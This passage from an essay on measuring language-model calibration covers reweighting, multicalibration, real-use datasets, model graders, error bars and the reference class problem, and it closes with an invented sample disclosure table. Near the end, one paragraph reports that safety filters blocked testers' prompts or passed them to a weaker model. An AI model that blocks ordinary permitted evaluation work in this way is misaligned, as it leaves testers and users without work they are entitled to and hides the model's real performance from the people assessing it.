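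| Labelled set → new set | No correction | Ordinary temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with similar representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42% | 37% | 8% | 11% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 34% | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35% | 66% | 66% | 21% |

Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but from MNIST to SVHN it produced more than twice the calibration error of ordinary temperature scaling. Park and colleagues found that most MNIST images had weights close to zero in the second case, so few images influenced the correction. Even the full method left calibration errors of 9% to 22%. Without labels from the new set, a developer could not have known in advance which shifts weighting would handle well.

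Weights also have to be estimated again for each new group of users. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that a multicalibrated predictor can replace them. Write p for the prediction, Y for the outcome and w for the weight that turns the old population into the new one. Averaging p over the new population estimates the average outcome there, and the error of this estimate is

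E[w × (Y − p)]

taken over the old population. Multicalibration keeps this quantity small for every weighting in the chosen collection, so the estimate is good for every new population that one of those weightings describes.

In the example with hard and easy questions, a predictor that gives 0.60 for hard questions and 0.95 for easy ones averages 0.915 over a sample with 10% hard questions. The same predictor can be used unchanged for a company where 40% of the questions are hard. A developer could therefore correct the model's confidence once, and each customer could estimate accuracy by averaging the corrected confidence over its own ungraded questions.

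This method still assumes that the relation between questions and correctness stays the same in real use. The version that Kim and colleagues use guarantees only accurate averages, not calibration at each level of confidence. A customer also can't use the estimate to check calibration, because it already assumes that the model's confidence is accurate.

### What people ask

The largest public collections of real conversations come from unusual users. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their conversations. These users came through Hugging Face, a website mainly for software developers. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from websites that attracted people who wanted to try and compare new models.

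Companies have better data but publish only summaries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million conversations from consumer accounts. By July 2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, seeking information 24% and writing 24%. Over the whole sample, computer programming made up 4.2% and mathematical calculation 3%. Mathematics and programming benchmarks alone would therefore cover about 7% of the messages. Trivia sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA are closest to the messages that seek information, but those messages also include questions about current events, products and recipes.

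The mix differs between products. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classed 36% of conversations on Claude's website as computer and mathematical tasks. The two companies' different categories are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A single set of weights for "real use" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the products.

These summaries can still supply weights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic estimates the share of conversations on each topic without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups with enough different users. These shares allow post-stratification by topic, but they can't be used to judge whether the questions within a topic are harder than those in a benchmark.

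The mix of questions in a benchmark about everyday matters may not match how often people ask about each one. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,000 questions and answers about British government, generated from the text of the government's website. The questions cover a lot of what the government publishes, but a rule that thousands of people ask about may have no more questions than one that hardly anyone looks up.

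For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The project's web page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, doesn't mention drawing the questions from what people ask chatbots. An earlier Full Fact trial tested chatbots on false claims and fake images, so its error rate wouldn't apply to ordinary questions.

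Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day, partly to see whether their answers changed. Repeating the questions doesn't make them more representative. Even if they were a random sample of the questions people really ask, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, however many days the test ran. Full Fact also judges whether chatbots communicate uncertainty, but its five criteria don't include calibration.

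The study also found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer is right for some users and wrong for others who type the same words. Accuracy therefore depends on where users live as well as on the kind of question, so it is a strong assumption that accuracy within each kind is stable.

### Grading real conversations

The direct alternative is to draw a random sample of real conversations and grade the model's answers. This needs no weights, and it includes whatever users ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted factual claims from the answers and checked them:

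| Model | Answers with at least one major factual error |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% |
| o3 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions incorrectly. That figure isn't directly comparable to the rate at which ChatGPT misleads its users, since the model had no web access on SimpleQA and the benchmark's makers had kept questions that earlier models failed. Still, anyone who used the SimpleQA result to estimate that rate would have been far off.

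The system card gives error rates for these conversations but no measure of calibration. Later reports don't seem to include one either, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in those they reviewed in 2026.

One obstacle is that ordinary answers rarely come with a confidence level, so the evaluator has to obtain one and decide whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer. Many requests, such as making an email friendlier, also have no right answer. It is reasonable to grade only the factual claims, but the result then describes only part of the model's use.

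Another obstacle is the number of graded answers required. The 5-point margin calculated earlier takes about 250 answers with confidence near 80%. If only 5% of real answers have that confidence, the evaluator would have to grade about 5,000 to get that many. The evaluator can grade fewer answers by computing the confidence first and then grading a random 250 from each bin. Selecting by confidence doesn't change the accuracy within each bin, and the evaluator can count the answers in each bin without grading them all.

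### When the grader makes mistakes

Human grading is slow, so companies use models as graders, and these make errors. OpenAI had people check claims that its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader about 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even if they were right, an error rate of a few percent depends heavily on who does the grading when people and the grader disagree this often.

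Like errors in an answer key, grading errors can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The grader will accept 76% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence. An evaluator who knows both rates can recover the true accuracy, since (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8, but only if the rates are the same for all kinds of question.

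A better method is to have people grade a random part of the sample and use the grading model on all of it. Suppose people accept 78% of the answers they check. The grading model accepts 85% of those same answers, but only 82% of the whole sample. The checked answers were apparently a little better than the rest, so the evaluator should lower the estimate. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use is

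estimate = 0.78 − β × (0.85 − 0.82)

where β reflects how closely the grading model's verdicts follow the human ones. If β is 0.6, the estimate is 76.2%. The grading model can be consistently too lenient without biasing the result, because the formula uses only the difference between its two averages.

The gain in precision depends on how well the grading model predicts human grades. Zhang and colleagues show that adding the model's grades improves precision as much as multiplying the number of human grades by 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the share of answers that people checked and R² is the share of the variation in human grades that the model explains. If people check 10% of the answers and R² is 0.5, 100 human grades combined with the model's grades are as precise as about 180 human grades alone.

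*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that standard corrections of this type assume that whether a case gets a human rating doesn't depend on the text or the rater. Thumbs-down ratings violate this assumption because users give them to answers they already dislike and miss errors they can't recognise.

### Privacy and change over time

Grading real conversations usually requires a person or a model to read them. The researchers who studied ChatGPT's use relied on automated classifiers and never saw the messages. They checked the classifiers against human judgments on public conversations from *WildChat*. A company could test its grading model the same way, but the model might make different errors on conversations from the company's own users.

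The sample excludes users who opt out of sharing their conversations. If lawyers and doctors opt out more often than others, a random sample of the remaining conversations will contain too few professional questions. The evaluator then has to go back to weighting, which requires the company to know at least how many of its users are lawyers and doctors.

The mix of questions also changes quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. If accuracy within work and non-work messages had stayed the same, an evaluator could have reweighted the older results to match the new mix, with an effective sample size 86% of the original. But answers also go out of date. Full Fact found chatbots presenting old policies and figures as current, and an evaluator could not detect such errors by reweighting last year's graded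 answers.

Grading a small sample of real answers can show whether the weighted estimate is still right. In the example, the weighted estimate was 91.5% accuracy for answers given with 80% confidence. If the company grades 100 such answers from this month's conversations and only 80 are right, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the mix of questions has changed since the company set the weights, or the model is less accurate on real questions than on benchmark questions of the same kind.

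## Which question distribution should a calibration claim name?

A calibration claim should name the questions that people asked the product during a stated period, and give separate results for groups of questions that the company listed before testing. Suppose a company advertises a medical assistant as "calibrated", and the nurse from the earlier example asks it about a heart drug in Portuguese and gets an answer with 80% confidence. What she can conclude depends on whether the company tested the assistant on an exam, its users' questions, particular groups of those questions, the worst mix it could think of, or her own questions.

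### A fixed benchmark

If the assistant is calibrated on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the nurse knows how far to trust an answer given with 80% confidence on that exam, but her own questions are in another language and don't come with four options. Zollo and colleagues note that even the mathematical guarantee behind their calibration method no longer holds when the test questions come from a different distribution than the questions used to fit it.

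Anyone with access to the assistant and the answer key can easily check a benchmark claim by rerunning the test. But the company can also easily inflate its result by training the assistant on the exam questions, or by trying ten exams and advertising the best score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden questions. Hidden questions make it harder to train for the test, but they don't make the test more like a nurse's daily work.

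### What error bars cover

Error bars can make an exam result look more general than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary from one draw to another:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

Here a is accuracy and n is the number of questions. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 exam answers with 80% confidence and 78% are right. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 75% to 81%, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration.

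The formula assumes that the questions are independent. But an exam may ask five questions about one patient, and a model that misunderstands the case may get all five wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for questions that belong to the same cluster:

clustered error² = standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − a)(s_j − a)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the 1,000 questions came from 200 patients and the assistant got each patient's five questions all right or all wrong, the standard error would rise to 2.9 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.

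Intervals of this kind are less reliable on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which avoid this problem.

Each of these intervals applies only to the population its questions were drawn from. With a million exam questions, the standard error would be about 0.04 points, but the assistant could still be badly overconfident on the nurse's questions.

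NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has a larger margin of error, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Neither figure applies to questions unlike those in the benchmark.

Few benchmark makers draw their questions at random, so it is often unclear which population the error bars refer to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 7% relied entirely on random sampling, and another 10% combined it with other methods. At least 27% used datasets that were easy to obtain. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results don't predict how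 a model handles larger numbers.

Some researchers recommend that benchmark makers state what they want to measure and sample questions to represent it. Anyone who bases a calibration claim on a benchmark should at least explain how its makers chose the questions.

### The questions users ask

The claim could instead cover every question clinicians asked the assistant in September. If the assistant is calibrated on those questions, an answer picked at random from the ones it gave with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being right. That 80% is a sensible starting point for the nurse if she has no reason to think her question is unusual.

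But common questions dominate the average, so it can hide severe overconfidence on a rarer kind, such as questions about drug doses.

To support the claim, the company has to grade about 250 answers at each confidence level for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Outsiders can't check the result unless the company gives an auditor access to the conversations. The company could game the claim by counting only the hospitals where the assistant does well, or by making it refuse hard questions and leaving those questions out.

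A calibration claim should also include a date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared the prompts used to train models to follow instructions with the prompts people later wrote. Larger shifts between the two were associated with worse performance after release. The study measured response quality, not calibration, but an old calibration figure becomes doubtful if accuracy changes without a matching change in confidence.

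### Listed groups and the worst mix

With separate results for drug doses, for Portuguese and for doses in Portuguese, the nurse can look up the group closest to her question. Separate results require more grading. Ten groups that don't overlap, each tested at five confidence levels, would take over 12,000 graded answers. The company could leave out groups where the assistant does badly, or define groups so broadly that opposite errors cancel. It could also test 50 groups and publish the 12 that look best, so it should publish its list of groups before grading any answers.

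Results for each group also give the worst possible calibration error for any mix of the groups. Suppose that at 80% confidence, accuracy in each of 12 groups is within 5 points of 80%. Then accuracy on any mix of those groups is also within 5 points, because it is an average of the groups' accuracies. This helps a hospital that doesn't yet know what its staff will ask, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same there.

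The worst group's measured error is partly due to chance. If the assistant were perfectly calibrated in all 12 groups and the company graded 250 answers in each, the worst group would still appear to be off by about 5 points on average. A worst-case claim also depends on which mixes the company considers plausible, and leaving out Portuguese could improve the result. But some limit is necessary, because if any selection of questions counted, someone could select only the ones a model gets wrong, and every model that makes mistakes would fail.

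### The user's own questions

The nurse would learn most from a claim about her own questions, but she would struggle to check it, because few users can grade enough answers. A company could therefore falsely advertise an assistant as "calibrated for you" with little risk of being caught.

A hospital is in a better position because its staff may ask enough questions in a month for a pharmacist to grade 250 answers that the model gave with 80% confidence. The hospital would then have a calibration figure for its own use, and the company couldn't influence which questions it included. Companies should make such tests easy by letting customers export questions, answers and confidences together.

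### Two predictors that disagree

Two well-calibrated predictors can give the nurse different probabilities even when the population and the groups are fixed. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that this disagreement can be used to improve the predictors. They accept that the right reference class for one person's probability can't be determined from data, but they claim that an organisation making many predictions need never be left with two equally well-supported predictors that often disagree.

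The procedure starts by choosing ε, the largest difference between the two predictions that the organisation will tolerate. It then has these steps:

1. Collect the cases where the predictions differ by more than ε.
2. Divide them into cases where predictor 1 is higher and cases where predictor 2 is higher.
3. Measure how often the event happened in the larger part. The predictors' averages there differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be wrong by more than ε/2.
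4. Correct that predictor on those cases, and repeat until the predictions differ by more than ε in at most a share ε of all cases.

As in multicalibration, each correction lowers the Brier score, so the process has to end.

In the earlier multicalibration example, one predictor sets confidence by topic and the other by language. Both are perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 answers, but one gives the nurse a confidence of 0.85 and the other gives 0.60.

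| Questions | Answers | Accuracy | By topic | By language | By topic, corrected | By language, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, in Portuguese | 100 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Medical, in other languages | 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Other, in Portuguese | 100 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Other, in other languages | 400 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

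With ε set to 0.05, the predictors disagree on 600 answers. The topic predictor is higher on the 200 answers in Portuguese, where it averages 0.80 but accuracy is 0.60, so each of its predictions there is lowered by 0.20. Accuracy is 0.80 on the 400 answers in the last row, so both predictors' values change by 0.05 there. After these changes, the predictors differ by at most 0.05, and the nurse gets 0.65 or 0.60, depending on the predictor.

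Agreement doesn't guarantee that the predictors are right. Both still give 0.85 to medical questions in other languages, where accuracy is 0.90. They never disagreed there, so the procedure never checked those answers. A third predictor that used both topic and language could expose the error if the organisation set ε slightly lower.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that, leaving out constant factors, the procedure would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases to bring two predictors that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 within 0.05 of each other in 95% of cases. The number of labelled cases doesn't grow with the complexity of the predictors or the amount of information about each case. For the medical assistant, each labelled case is a graded answer, and grading 34,000 answers at five minutes each would take over 2,800 hours.

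The guarantee also holds only for the population that supplied the cases. If the company reconciles two predictors on questions from British hospitals, they may disagree again on questions from Portuguese hospitals. So the company still has to choose a target distribution.

A more optimistic view is that better models can find the right reference class themselves. The usual advice is to pick a class that is narrow, contains enough data to be reliable, and is defined only by relevant features. In ordinary statistics these aims conflict, because a narrower class contains fewer cases. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) argues that deep neural networks can sometimes achieve all three, since they can use a very large number of features and still predict new cases well. Roth and Tolbert object that equally accurate networks often disagree about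 the same individuals, which is hard to explain if each has found the right class.

### What a score means for one person

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) is more sceptical about what calibration offers individuals. The paper is about risk scores, such as predictions of whether someone will commit a crime. Many writers on fairness argue that if a score is calibrated within racial groups, it "means the same thing" for members of each group. Hu objects that every person also belongs to many other groups.

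In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome happens to 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but this doesn't establish which of these percentages applies to Emily.

Adding more groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. For any other predictor, someone could form a group from the people it got wrong. Hu also points out that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's frequency and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

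Hu mostly addresses a different question from Roth and Tolbert. Hu asks what anyone is justified in believing about Emily based on a score, while Roth and Tolbert ask whether two well-supported predictors can disagree about a large share of people. Both papers accept that the problem remains for a single person. Hu also grants that calibration within more groups may make predictions more accurate.

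Roth and Tolbert disagree with Hu about how much the unsolved part matters. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the problem "may have limited bite" where organisations make many predictions. Hu, responding to an earlier paper on the same procedure, argues that calibration appeals to people because it seems to give them a way to interpret each score, and that better accuracy across a population doesn't provide one.

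Applying the procedure to Hu's example supports Roth and Tolbert up to a point. One predictor gives 0.80 to everyone with a score of 8, and another uses the frequency for each sex. They disagree about all the women, and the data would lower Emily's figure to 0.675, close to the 0.70 that takes all three features into account. But the disagreement could return if someone recorded another relevant feature, such as Emily's employment.

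Roth and Tolbert's result gives the company a good reason to test the medical assistant's confidence against rival predictors. The nurse also has good reason, from Hu's argument, to read "80%" as the success rate of a named group of answers, which may not be the best group for judging the answer she received.

### What companies report now

Companies seldom publish calibration figures, so the question of which distribution a figure covers rarely arises. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine recent model reports. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. This would be an improvement, since the benchmark's name would at least identify the questions. But they call calibration "a basic property of every model" and a "population-level property" without saying which population. *Complex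 Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also defines calibration without mentioning a set of questions. It lists poor measurement of calibration and poor testing on new distributions as separate weaknesses of current benchmarks, although a calibration claim about real use requires both good measurement and good testing on new distributions.

Leaderboards name their benchmarks, and Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam has a calibration column. But readers can't tell from a benchmark's name that its makers kept questions because models failed them.

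OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates from its main safety tests don't represent average traffic, because the tests use difficult conversations based on real use and built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card included the same warning. These tests measure how often a model responds safely, but a calibration figure could carry the same kind of warning.

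OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with GPT-5, includes the question distribution and the test conditions in its title. It also shows why a report should specify what it counts. The 22.0% error rate given earlier for o3 is the share of its answers with at least one major error, while only 12.7% of its factual claims were wrong. A confidence of 80% could likewise refer to one claim or to a whole answer.

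How often each model declines to answer can also affect a comparison. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. So even on the same benchmark, calibration figures for the two models' answers would cover different questions.

The model that a calibration claim describes may not answer every question users ask. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because safety filters blocked some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a medical assistant worked this way, a calibration figure for the main model alone would not cover all the answers users see.

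### A model statement

The company could replace the word "calibrated" with a statement like this one, in which all the details are invented:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2 with web search, including answers from the backup model |
| Confidence | The percentage beside each answer, to the nearest 10; it refers to the whole answer |
| Source of questions | Clinicians at 14 hospitals in Britain and Portugal |
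| Dates | September 1–30, 2026; the figures expire after six months or at the next model update |
| Selection rule | A random draw from all answers with 80% confidence that a pharmacist can check, plus extra random draws from small groups; users who opted out of sharing (11%) are missing |
| Abstention rule | The assistant declines when its confidence is below 50%; it declined 9% of questions, which don't count here |
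| Groups checked | Drug doses, questions in Portuguese, and doses in Portuguese; the company published this list in August |
| Grading | Two pharmacists grade each answer without seeing its confidence, and a third settles disagreements |
| Sample size | 2,200 graded answers |

The results for answers with 80% confidence would follow, with 95% margins of error:

| Group | Graded answers | Accuracy |
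|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 79% ± 3 |
| Drug doses | 400 | 74% ± 4 |
| Questions in Portuguese | 400 | 76% ± 4 |
| Drug doses in Portuguese | 400 | 66% ± 5 |

The company would publish a similar table for each of the other confidence levels. It could then fairly claim that answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time across all its users' questions in September. The nurse, who asked in Portuguese about a dose, should expect an answer like hers to be right about two thirds of the time, and check it before giving the drug.
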